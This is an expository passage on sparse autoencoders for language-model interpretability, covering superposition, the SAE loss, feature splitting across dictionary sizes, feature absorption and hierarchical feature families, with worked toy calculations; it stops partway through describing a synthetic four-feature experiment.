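# Hierarchical feature families in sparse autoencoders: splitting, absorption and the geometry of categorical concepts

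## How sparse autoencoders work and what a feature family is

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to study the inside of a much larger one. It takes the vector of numbers that a language model computes at some point in a text and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry stands for something a person can recognise, such as a comma, a French word or a mention of a bird. The method appeals to them partly because they don't have to list the concepts in advance.

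Many concepts form hierarchies, and it isn't obvious how an SAE's dictionary should represent them. Suppose a language model has learned that an owl is a bird and that a bird is an animal. The dictionary could have one entry for owls that includes everything about birds and animals, or separate entries for "animal", "bird" and "owl" that all activate on a sentence about an owl. Training produces an arrangement that gives a low loss, which may not be the one a person would choose.

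### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to later ones, which makes it a natural object of study. An activation vector $\mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{R}^n$ is the value of the residual stream at one token and one layer.

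The working assumption behind SAEs is that concepts correspond to directions in this space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes the activation as $s_1 W_1 + s_2 W_2 + \dots$, where $s_i$ is the strength with which feature $i$ is present and $W_i$ is its direction. The classic evidence is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The assumption covers only the step from features to activations, so working out from raw text whether a feature such as "bird" is present can be arbitrarily nonlinear.

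A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. In superposition, a network uses these extra directions to store more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense (active on most inputs), the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but sparse features are rarely active at the same time. If large models also use superposition, single neurons will respond to mixtures of unrelated features,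 and recovering the features means searching for directions while assuming that only a few are active at once.

### The autoencoder and its loss

An SAE turns that assumption into a training objective. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

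The encoder computes $M$ weighted sums of the activation and passes them through a nonlinearity $\sigma$, which sets most of them to zero and leaves none negative. Each of the $M$ resulting units is a latent, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly latent $i$ fires. The decoder multiplies each firing strength by that latent's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results to a bias, so that $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i \mathbf{d}_i$. The encoder therefore determines when a latent fires, while the decoder determines what it contributes, and the equations don't require the two to match. Lieberum and colleagues initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and then let the two diverge during training.

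The dictionary size $M$ is much larger than $n$. The SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, have from about 16,000 to about a million latents each. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024).

Training adjusts all the weights to lower a loss with two main parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})).$$

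The squared distance is the reconstruction error, $S$ is a penalty on using many latents, and $\lambda$ weights the penalty against the error. Some versions add an auxiliary term to revive latents that have stopped firing. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the same pair of maps and the same two-part loss. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that, for a fixed dictionary size and training method, increasing sparsity typically makes reconstruction worse.

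Sparsity itself has two common measures. L0 is the number of latents active on an input (papers usually report the average over many inputs), and L1 is the sum of their activations. L0 is what people care about, but it jumps in whole steps and so gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. The main versions of the SAE differ in how they get around this:

- L1 SAEs use the ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative values with zero, and set $S$ to the L1 sum.
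- TopK SAEs keep the $K$ largest values on each input, zero the rest and need no penalty at all.
- JumpReLU SAEs zero any value below a threshold that each latent learns for itself, and penalise L0 directly by means of an approximate gradient.

The L1 penalty makes a latent's activation too small whenever its feature is present. If a single latent points exactly along a feature of true strength $s$, with a direction of length 1, the loss is $(s - f)^2 + \lambda f$, where $f$ is the latent's activation. This loss is smallest at $f = s - \lambda/2$ rather than at $f = s$. Halving a latent's activation and doubling the length of its decoder direction would also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so training usually holds every decoder direction to length 1 to prevent this.

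A low loss, meaning good reconstruction with few active latents, is only a proxy for the goal of finding the model's own features. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE that activates a single latent per input. It could reconstruct everything perfectly by scattering latents densely across the whole space, but we would learn nothing from it. When features form a hierarchy, an SAE can also do well on the proxy without finding the model's own features.

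### Latents, features and probes

Early SAE papers used "feature" for both the units of the dictionary and the properties those units were supposed to capture. Lieberum and colleagues draw a distinction that matters for hierarchies. They call the SAE's units latents, whose weights anyone can inspect, and reserve "feature" for a property that the language model itself represents, whose existence is a hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions of "feature", including any function of the input and any property that humans can understand. They leaned towards properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but admitted that this definition was slightly circular.

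Latents don't always match features one to one. Some latents are dead, meaning they never fire; Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures. A latent may also merge features that are independent in the model. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. A single "red triangle" latent can fire in place of separate "red" and "triangle" latents, which lowers L0, even though colour and shape are unrelated.

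To say that a latent has missed its feature, one needs some other way of finding the feature. The usual yardstick is a linear probe. Researchers collect activations, label each one (bird or no bird), and fit a linear classifier:

$$P(\text{bird} \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)}}.$$

The weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ then estimates the "bird" direction, and we can judge a latent by comparing its hits and misses with the classifier's. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method for image networks and compared probes to thermometers, because they take a reading without changing the model.

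Probes are a useful yardstick, but a probe's reading doesn't prove that the model uses the property, or even that it learned it. In one of Alain and Bengio's experiments, on recognising handwritten digits, passing the images through random, untrained layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Probes also depend on labels, so someone has to decide beforehand that "bird" is a natural category for the model, which is the kind of assumption SAEs were meant to avoid.

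### What makes a parent a parent

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) defines hierarchy by implication. Feature $p$ is the parent of feature $c$ if $c \Rightarrow p$, meaning that $p$ is active whenever $c$ is. For example, "comma" implies "punctuation mark", and "bird" implies "animal". The reverse doesn't hold, since many animals aren't birds. A parent and its children form a feature family. Families can nest because implication is transitive. If "owl" implies "bird" and "bird" implies "animal", then "owl" implies "animal".

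Correlation is a much weaker relation than hierarchy. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) illustrates the difference with artificial data. In the hierarchical version, $p$ is active on 25% of inputs, and $c$ is active on 20% of those and never otherwise. In the correlated version, $c$ is also active on 10% of the inputs without $p$. It is still twice as likely to be active with $p$ as without it, but $p$ is absent from 7.5 of every 12.5 inputs where $c$ is active, so it is present in only 40% of them. "Owl" and "night" are presumably correlated in this way, since each makes the other more likely but neither guarantees the other.

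Implication alone isn't enough to pick out sensible families, because a feature that is always on would count as the parent of every other feature. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Tree SAE* when they looked for hierarchies among latents with the standard test, which measures the share of a child's firings on which the parent also fires. One latent with no discernible meaning fired on 20% of tokens and passed the test as the parent of most of the less frequent latents that they could interpret. Another fired mainly on words such as "today" and "morning", but the test assigned it a child that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent was faintly active wherever the political latent fired. The test can also reject a genuine family if the parent latent doesn't fire on some of its children, as happens in feature absorption. The definition of a family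 should therefore apply to features, with firing patterns among latents as evidence, and should also require the child to be a *kind* of the parent.

That last condition rules out part-whole relations. A wing is part of a bird, but not a kind of bird. "Wing" also doesn't imply "bird", since aircraft and hospitals have wings too. Even a part that appeared only with its whole, and so satisfied the implication, would not belong to the family, because it isn't a kind of that whole.

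Researchers who need a ready-made list of kinds use WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began in 1985. Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993) describe in *Introduction to WordNet* how it groups words into sets of synonyms, one set per meaning, and links the sets by relations. One relation is "is a kind of", which they test by asking whether English speakers accept the sentence "An x is a (kind of) y". Part-whole is a separate relation, tested with "A y has an x". The kind-of links lead from "canary" up to finch, then passerine, bird, vertebrate and animal. By 1993 the database held about 48,800 noun meanings, in hierarchies that seldom went more than a dozen levels deep.

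WordNet also stores shared information only once. The entry for "tree" points to "plant", inherits what is true of all plants, and adds only what sets trees apart. When Miller and colleagues wrote, it was disputed whether human memory works this way. People took less time to confirm that a canary can sing than that it can fly, and longest to confirm that it has skin, as if "has skin" were stored higher up, with "animal". But they also confirmed that a robin is a bird faster than that an ostrich is, although both words sit under "bird" in the same way. Miller and colleagues kept the inheritance design and attributed the timings that didn't fit it to how people use words.

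A language model could differ from WordNet at any of these points. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) aptly calls WordNet's kind-of graph its "operational definition" of semantic hierarchy. The graph records relations between word meanings, but one has to measure whether a model's "animal" feature is active whenever "owl" appears in the input.

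### An animal of length 5

A small example based on the idea of inheritance lets us work through the later arguments with numbers. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes the vector for "corgi" as the vector for "dog" plus a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

Take three kinds of animal: bird, mammal and fish. Every animal activation contains the same shared part $\mathbf{a}$, of length 3, plus a part of length 4 for its kind. For a bird,

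$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{bird}} = \mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{bird}}, \qquad \|\mathbf{a}\| = 3, \quad \|\mathbf{b}_{\text{bird}}\| = 4, \quad \mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}_{\text{bird}} = 0,$$

and likewise for mammal and fish. The second part is the offset, the child's vector minus the parent's. Since it is at a right angle to the shared part, Pythagoras gives a total length of $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$. Real activations carry a great deal besides (grammar, position, the topic of the page), and the example leaves all of that out.

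Because the animal direction is at a right angle to the part of each vector that specifies the kind of animal, a measurement along it gives exactly 3 for a bird, a mammal or a fish. If the angle between the two parts of the bird vector were 60 degrees instead, the same measurement would give 5 for a bird, and the vector's total length would be about 6.1. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, argue that in language models, "animal" is at a right angle to "mammal minus animal", while *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* argues that hierarchical geometry does not have to depend on exactly perpendicular directions. The right angle is an assumption for now, and the evidence on it comes later.

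An SAE could represent these activations with four latents, one for the shared animal part and one for each of the three offsets, much like WordNet's hierarchy. Or it could use only three, pointing along $\mathbf{x}_{\text{bird}}$, $\mathbf{x}_{\text{mammal}}$ and $\mathbf{x}_{\text{fish}}$, each including the animal part. Both dictionaries can reconstruct every activation exactly, so the choice between them depends on the sparsity penalty, not the reconstruction error.

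## How larger dictionaries split a feature

Where a small dictionary has one latent for a topic, a larger one trained on the same activations often has several narrower ones. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic called this feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained SAEs on the activations of 512 neurons in a very small language model with a single transformer layer. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents.

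### Base64 text in a one-layer model

Base64 encodes binary data, such as an image in an email, as letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

Together, the three latents covered about the same tokens as the original. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third's pattern was unclear until Bricken and colleagues noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Its strongest examples contained stretches that decode to readable text, unlike those of the other two.

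The latents that a feature splits into in the larger SAE also differ in how they affect the model's predictions. The digit latent lowers the probability of another digit much more than the letter latent does. The model's tokenizer merges neighbouring digits, so that "89" is one token, and the token after a digit token is therefore probably not a digit. A latent for the word "the" in mathematical writing split in a similar way. In a smaller dictionary, it raised the probability of generic words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The 16,384-latent SAE had one version for machine learning, which favoured "dataset" and "classifier", and another for field theory, which favoured "gauge" and "Lagrangian".

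Bricken and colleagues linked latents across dictionaries by how much their firing overlapped. They found that some latents split and others merged, so a fine latent could descend from two coarse ones and the links did not form a tree. This is a problem for recovering a hierarchy like WordNet's by training SAEs of increasing size and linking their latents.

They also conjectured that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters of similar directions. A smaller dictionary would represent the same features less specifically and so provide a "summary" of the model. If so, dictionary size would matter less than it seems to, because every size would describe the same features at a different resolution. This conjecture shaped later work.

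### From one million latents to 34 million

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) moved from the one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. In each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token.

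A "San Francisco" latent in the smallest SAE split into two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The largest SAE also had latents for particular places in the city, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, with decoder directions close to that of its Golden Gate Bridge latent.

Larger SAEs also added latents that did not subdivide existing ones. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a group of earthquake latents in the two larger SAEs with no counterpart in the same neighbourhood of the smallest one, where even the nearest latents seemed unrelated. The largest SAE was still incomplete, since the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although Claude could list them all.

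Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared. The researchers checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). In all three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest SAE had only about 12 million live latents, because 65% of its dictionary was dead. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of roughly a billion live latents. An SAE can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own by combining others. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City.

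### Why a split lowers the loss

The 3-4-5 example shows why frequency matters so much. Suppose an SAE has one latent for the whole animal family, and that it points along the shared part $\mathbf{a}$. On a bird token it reconstructs $\mathbf{a}$ and misses the offset $\mathbf{b}_{\text{bird}}$, which leaves a squared error of $4^2 = 16$. The same goes for mammals and fish. (In training, the latent would tilt towards the commonest kind of animal and lower the error somewhat. Holding it along $\mathbf{a}$ keeps the sums simple.)

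Now add a latent along $\mathbf{b}_{\text{bird}}$. It can remove the whole error of 16 on bird tokens and changes nothing elsewhere, so the average error falls by 16 times the frequency of birds. In general, a child with frequency $p$ and an offset of length $r$ saves

$$\Delta = p\,r^2.$$

The table below gives made-up frequencies. It also includes earthquakes, which have no latent in this imaginary SAE, so a new latent would recover their whole vector, of length 5.

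| Candidate for a new latent | Share of tokens | Squared error without it | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal | 3% | 16 | 0.48 |
| Bird | 1% | 16 | 0.16 |
| Earthquake | 0.4% | 25 | 0.10 |
| Fish | 0.5% | 16 | 0.08 |

The best use of one extra latent in an SAE is to represent mammals, and the best use of a second is to represent birds. Earthquakes come next, ahead of fish, even though fish are more common, because the SAE already captures part of every fish vector. Distinctiveness can also change the order within the family. If the fish offset had length 6, its saving would be 0.18 and fish would come before birds. So splits and wholly new concepts compete for the same latents, and we should expect a larger dictionary to contain some of each, as Templeton and colleagues found.

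An L1 sparsity penalty shrinks the new latent's activation by $\lambda/2$, which reduces the net saving per occurrence from $r^2$ to $(r - \lambda/2)^2$. The order in the table stays the same for small $\lambda$, but adding a latent for an offset shorter than $\lambda/2$ never lowers the loss, however common the child is. This analysis identifies the dictionary with the lowest loss, but training adjusts all the latents at once and may not find that dictionary.

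Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a more general version of the argument, in which an SAE has a fixed number of latents to divide among features. If every feature is either off or on at the same strength, the best use of $N$ latents is to give one to each of the $N$ most common features, which fits the pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet. The derivation assumes that each latent serves a single feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The authors acknowledge that feature absorption violates these assumptions.

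A larger dictionary can also lower the loss without capturing anything new, by giving combinations such as "red triangle" their own latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can represent these with six latents, two of which activate for a blue square, while a larger one can have nine, one for each combination, so that only one activates. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a more extreme case, a distribution on which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents gets a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

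### Capital L and small l

The simplest kind of split is a clean partition, in which narrower latents replace a broad one and divide its inputs between them. Chanin and colleagues found one in a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents. They were looking for a single latent that fires on tokens beginning with the letter L, but found one for capital L and another for lowercase l.

They detected such splits with k-sparse probing. They first trained a linear probe for "begins with L" on all the SAE's latents, with an L1 penalty that pushed most of the weights towards zero. They then kept the $k$ latents with the largest weights and trained an ordinary probe on those alone. They scored this probe by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of L tokens that it identifies). If adding one more latent raised F1 by more than 0.03,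 they counted that latent as part of a split.

Suppose that 85% of the L tokens are lowercase and that the small-l latent fires on all of them and on nothing else. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.85, so its F1 is about 0.92. Adding the capital-L latent raises F1 to 1, an increase of 0.08. In the real SAEs, apparent splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1, and Chanin and colleagues chose the 0.03 threshold after inspecting these cases. For the letter N, F1 barely changed as they allowed more latents.

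Like all probes, the test depends on labels. It also misses a child latent when the parent latent still works, because the parent alone classifies well and adding the child does not improve F1.

Chanin and colleagues found that, among the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents, the sparser ones had more splits per letter. This is probably the colour-and-shape effect again. One active capital-L latent can represent both "L" and "capital", and this matters more when few latents can be active per token.

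*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports an apparently opposite result. Its networks had 64 hidden neurons and were trained on three small parity tasks, which limited how many meaningful features there could be. With a very weak sparsity penalty, the number of features in the SAE kept growing as the dictionary grew. With a stronger penalty the count levelled off, and with an excessive one the features disappeared. I don't think the two results conflict, since one counts all the features in a toy network and the other counts the latents for a single letter in a real one. A toy network also has no long tail of finer distinctions for extra latents to represent. But the result does mean that more sparsity doesn't always lead to more splitting.

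### Children beside a surviving parent

Most people would want a larger dictionary to keep its "animal" latent and add latents for the offsets to "bird" and "owl". An owl token would then activate both the general latent and the specific ones, and users could choose which level to work at.

Training does little to preserve this arrangement, which uses an extra active latent on every bird. A latent that contains both the animal part and the bird part makes the extra one unnecessary. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a more general theory, in which dictionary learning stably recovers a feature when turning that feature off leaves the range of the others unchanged. A parent fails this condition by definition, because turning "animal" off forces "bird" off as well. Instead, the parent latent often remains but stops firing on some of its children, which is called feature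 absorption.

### Cutting up a continuum

Capital and small letters are distinct, so a split between them follows a real boundary. Some features have no such boundaries. A compass direction, for example, can take any value around a circle. Researchers call such a feature a feature manifold, meaning that its possible values form a continuous curve or surface in activation space.

Michaud and colleagues trained L1-penalized SAEs on points from a plain circle. With 4, 8 or 24 latents, each latent covered an arc, and more latents meant narrower arcs and a slightly lower loss. The loss kept falling until dozens of latents covered the circle.

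A short calculation shows where the gain comes from. Suppose the latents point in evenly spaced directions and the SAE reproduces every point on a circle of radius 1 exactly. A point that lies on a latent's direction needs a total activation of 1. A point midway between two neighbouring directions, separated by an angle $\varphi$, needs both latents and a total of

$$\frac{1}{\cos(\varphi/2)}.$$

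This worst case is 1.41 with 4 latents, 1.08 with 8 and 1.01 with 24. Each larger dictionary lowers the L1 penalty, but by a smaller amount. The boundaries between latents are arbitrary, since rotating all the latents by a few degrees would move the boundaries and give an equally good dictionary.

Michaud and colleagues worried that this could waste most of a large SAE's latents. Suppose the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a manifold with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, adding latents to common manifolds continues to reduce the loss slightly on very many tokens, which outweighs the larger reductions available on rare features. In one simulation with a single such manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

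Real SAEs may not behave this way. The fine division depended on all the points lying at the same distance from the centre. When the researchers let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. This is probably because an encoder unit fires when a weighted sum passes a threshold, so it can't distinguish a long vector at a wide angle from a short one at a narrow angle. The strength of real features seems to vary, and Michaud and colleagues consider this the best argument against the pathological case.

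They also looked for groups of nearly parallel latents in Gemma Scope, which would be a sign that a feature had been split finely. In some of the SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined closely, those neighbours were all dead. However, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that SAE latents do tile some manifolds, and that similarity between the latents' directions may not be enough to reveal those manifolds. So the scarcity of nearly parallel latents in Gemma Scope doesn't rule out fine splitting.

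### Moving latents between dictionaries

If Bricken and colleagues' conjecture were right, a large SAE would contain a refined version of what a small SAE contains, and a large enough one would contain the true features. Leask and colleagues tested this with eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. They then repeated part of the work on two Gemma Scope SAEs.

Their first method, SAE stitching, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Reconstruction improves if the latent carries information the smaller SAE lacked, and gets worse if the smaller SAE already had that information, because it is now added twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by cosine similarity instead. A latent counts as "novel" if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with that of every latent in the smaller SAE. Otherwise it is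 a "reconstruction" latent, which should replace similar latents in the smaller SAE rather than be added alongside them. For Gemma Scope, the best threshold was 0.4.

Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 were novel relative to the SAE with 768 latents. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%, roughly half of the gap between the two SAEs. Swapping in the reconstruction latents closed the rest of the gap and reduced the number of active latents. Random variation between training runs doesn't explain the novel latents, because 94% of latents had a close match between SAEs of the same size.

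Some of the "novel" latents may be children of concepts that the smaller SAE already had. In the 3-4-5 example, a small SAE might have only an "animal" latent and then gain one that points along the whole bird vector. The new latent's cosine similarity with "animal" is 3/5, or 0.6, so it counts as novel at the GPT-2 threshold. It also passes the reconstruction test, because the error falls from 16 to 9 even though the stitched SAE now includes the animal part twice. In this simple geometry, a child latent improves the stitched SAE whenever its offset is longer than the shared part, which is the same as a cosine similarity below about 0.71. Leask and colleagues' main conclusion still holds, since the small SAE lacked the bird offset, but the count of 657 novel latents doesn't separate new subjects from finer distinctions within old ones.

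### Taking "Einstein" apart

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". To examine this, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which decomposes the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a model's activations. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE.

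A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for rugby included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. Those for the Android operating system included mobile phones, operating systems and, more surprisingly, Californian cities. To check that such lists were informative, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the right latent out of five. It succeeded 73% of the time on a sample of 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

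Leask and colleagues conclude that the latents of large SAEs often aren't atomic, and that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features. The evidence for the first claim seems good to me but is easy to overstate. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Some of the remainder is presumably noise, and some may be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A "bird" latent that contained the animal direction would also decompose, with "animal" accounting for 9/25 of its squared length, but that wouldn't make "bird" just a combination of other concepts. The meta-SAE also has a dictionary size of its own, so there is no more reason to consider its latents indivisible.

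### Choosing a size for the task

One response is to treat granularity as a choice instead of looking for one right dictionary size. Chanin and colleagues take this view of the letter L. The two latents are easy to identify, and whether one "L" latent or a pair is more useful depends on the researcher's goal. Leask and colleagues likewise recommend trying several sizes on the task at hand.

Their own tests suggest that this doesn't follow a simple rule. When they used the single best latent to classify texts from eight datasets, including the sentiment of product reviews and the language of a passage, the effect of dictionary size varied by dataset. In a test of removing one concept without disturbing others, larger SAEs tended to do worse, though not at every step. *Med-SegLens* (2026), which applies SAEs to models that outline structures in medical images, compared dictionaries 8, 16 and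 32 times the size of the activation vector. The middle size worked best, because the smallest gave broad, blurry latents and the largest had more splitting and many dead latents.

The pragmatic view seems right for clean partitions, where a user who wants the broader concept can add the two L latents together. It works less well for a continuum, because the pieces have no meaning of their own and the user first has to discover that they belong together. It helps little with absorption, because a user can choose the right granularity only if the latents cover what they appear to cover.

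## How a sparsity penalty makes a parent latent fall silent

With feature absorption, a "bird" latent might fire on robins, gulls and pigeons but not on owls. An "owl" latent fires on owl tokens instead, and its decoder direction includes the bird direction as well as whatever distinguishes owls. The reconstruction is fine, and everything that activates the "bird" latent is a bird, so someone browsing its examples would have no reason to suspect that it misses owls. Chanin and colleagues, who named the phenomenon, attribute it to the sparsity penalty, which is usually lower for one active latent than for two.

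### One parent and one child

The proof covers one parent feature and one child feature. Let $\mathbf{f}_1$ be the parent's direction and $\mathbf{f}_2$ the child's. The two directions are orthogonal unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 whenever it is present. An input can contain both features (with probability $p_{11}$), only the parent ($p_{10}$) or neither. It never contains only the child, because the child implies the parent.

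The SAE has one latent for each feature, uses ReLU and has no biases. A number $d$ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of absorption:

| Latent | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | $\mathbf{f}_1 - d\,\mathbf{f}_2$ | $\mathbf{f}_1$ |
| Child | $\mathbf{f}_2$ | $\mathbf{f}_2 + d\,\mathbf{f}_1$ |

At $d = 0$ there is no absorption, and each latent's encoder and decoder point along its own feature. As $d$ grows, the child latent's decoder includes more of the parent direction, and the parent latent's encoder puts a larger negative weight on the child direction.

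Write $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the activations of the parent and child latents. If the input contains only the parent, then

$$z_1 = (\mathbf{f}_1 - d\,\mathbf{f}_2)\cdot\mathbf{f}_1 = 1, \qquad z_2 = \mathbf{f}_2\cdot\mathbf{f}_1 = 0,$$

and the SAE outputs $\mathbf{f}_1$, which is correct. If the input contains both features, then

$$z_1 = (\mathbf{f}_1 - d\,\mathbf{f}_2)\cdot(\mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2) = 1 - d, \qquad z_2 = \mathbf{f}_2\cdot(\mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2) = 1,$$

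and the output is

$$(1-d)\,\mathbf{f}_1 + (\mathbf{f}_2 + d\,\mathbf{f}_1) = \mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2.$$

The parent latent falls short by $d$ and the child latent makes up exactly that amount. If neither feature is present, both latents are zero. Reconstruction is therefore perfect for every value of $d$, and only the sparsity penalty can favour one value over another.

The L1 sum is 1 when the parent appears alone and $(1-d) + 1 = 2 - d$ when both features appear. Its average over all inputs is

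$$p_{11}(2 - d) + p_{10}.$$

The average L1 penalty falls by $p_{11}$ for each unit of $d$, so more absorption always lowers the loss if the child ever occurs. In the toy model that Chanin and colleagues trained, the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, which gives $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$. The average L1 penalty is 0.30 with no absorption and 0.25 with full absorption. With full absorption, the parent latent never fires when the child is present, but its decoder direction is still exactly $\mathbf{f}_1$.

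The argument depends on the child never appearing alone. If it did, the SAE would output $\mathbf{f}_2 + d\,\mathbf{f}_1$ and add a parent that wasn't there, for a squared error of $d^2$. The paper doesn't work out this case, but it is a short step from the same formulas. If the child appears alone with probability $p_{01}$, the part of the loss that depends on $d$ is $p_{01}d^2 - \lambda p_{11}d$, which is lowest at

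$$d = \frac{\lambda\,p_{11}}{2\,p_{01}},$$

or at $d = 1$ if that value is above 1. For independent features and a small penalty, the best $d$ is close to zero. As the child's solo appearances become rarer, the best $d$ rises, and under strict hierarchy even a tiny penalty is enough for full absorption.

### Holding the decoders to length 1

The proof has a gap because it lets the child latent's decoder, $\mathbf{f}_2 + d\,\mathbf{f}_1$, get longer as $d$ grows, reaching a length of $\sqrt{2}$ at full absorption. Training usually holds every decoder direction to length 1, so some of the apparent saving might come only from the extra length.

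The paper doesn't check this, but we can repeat the calculation with the length fixed. The child latent's decoder becomes $(\mathbf{f}_2 + d\,\mathbf{f}_1)/\sqrt{1+d^2}$, and the latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+d^2}$ instead of 1 to contribute the same vector. When both features are present, the L1 cost is

$$(1 - d) + \sqrt{1 + d^2}.$$

The penalty falls continuously as $d$ increases from 0 to 1, from 2 at $d = 0$ to about 1.62 at $d = 0.5$ and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ at $d = 1$. The conclusion therefore still holds, but the reduction is smaller. With the toy model's rates, the average penalty drops from 0.30 to about 0.27 instead of 0.25. The calculation also assumes that parent and child are equally strong, and the reduction changes when their lengths differ.

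### Four features in 50 dimensions

Chanin and colleagues tested whether training produces this solution in a simple synthetic setting. They assigned four features to perpendicular unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space and created each activation by adding up the vectors of whichever features were present, always at strength 1. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. They trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million of these activations. There was no superposition and there were as many latents as features, so only the firing pattern should have made the task hard.

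When the four features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them. Each latent matched one feature in both its encoder and its decoder.

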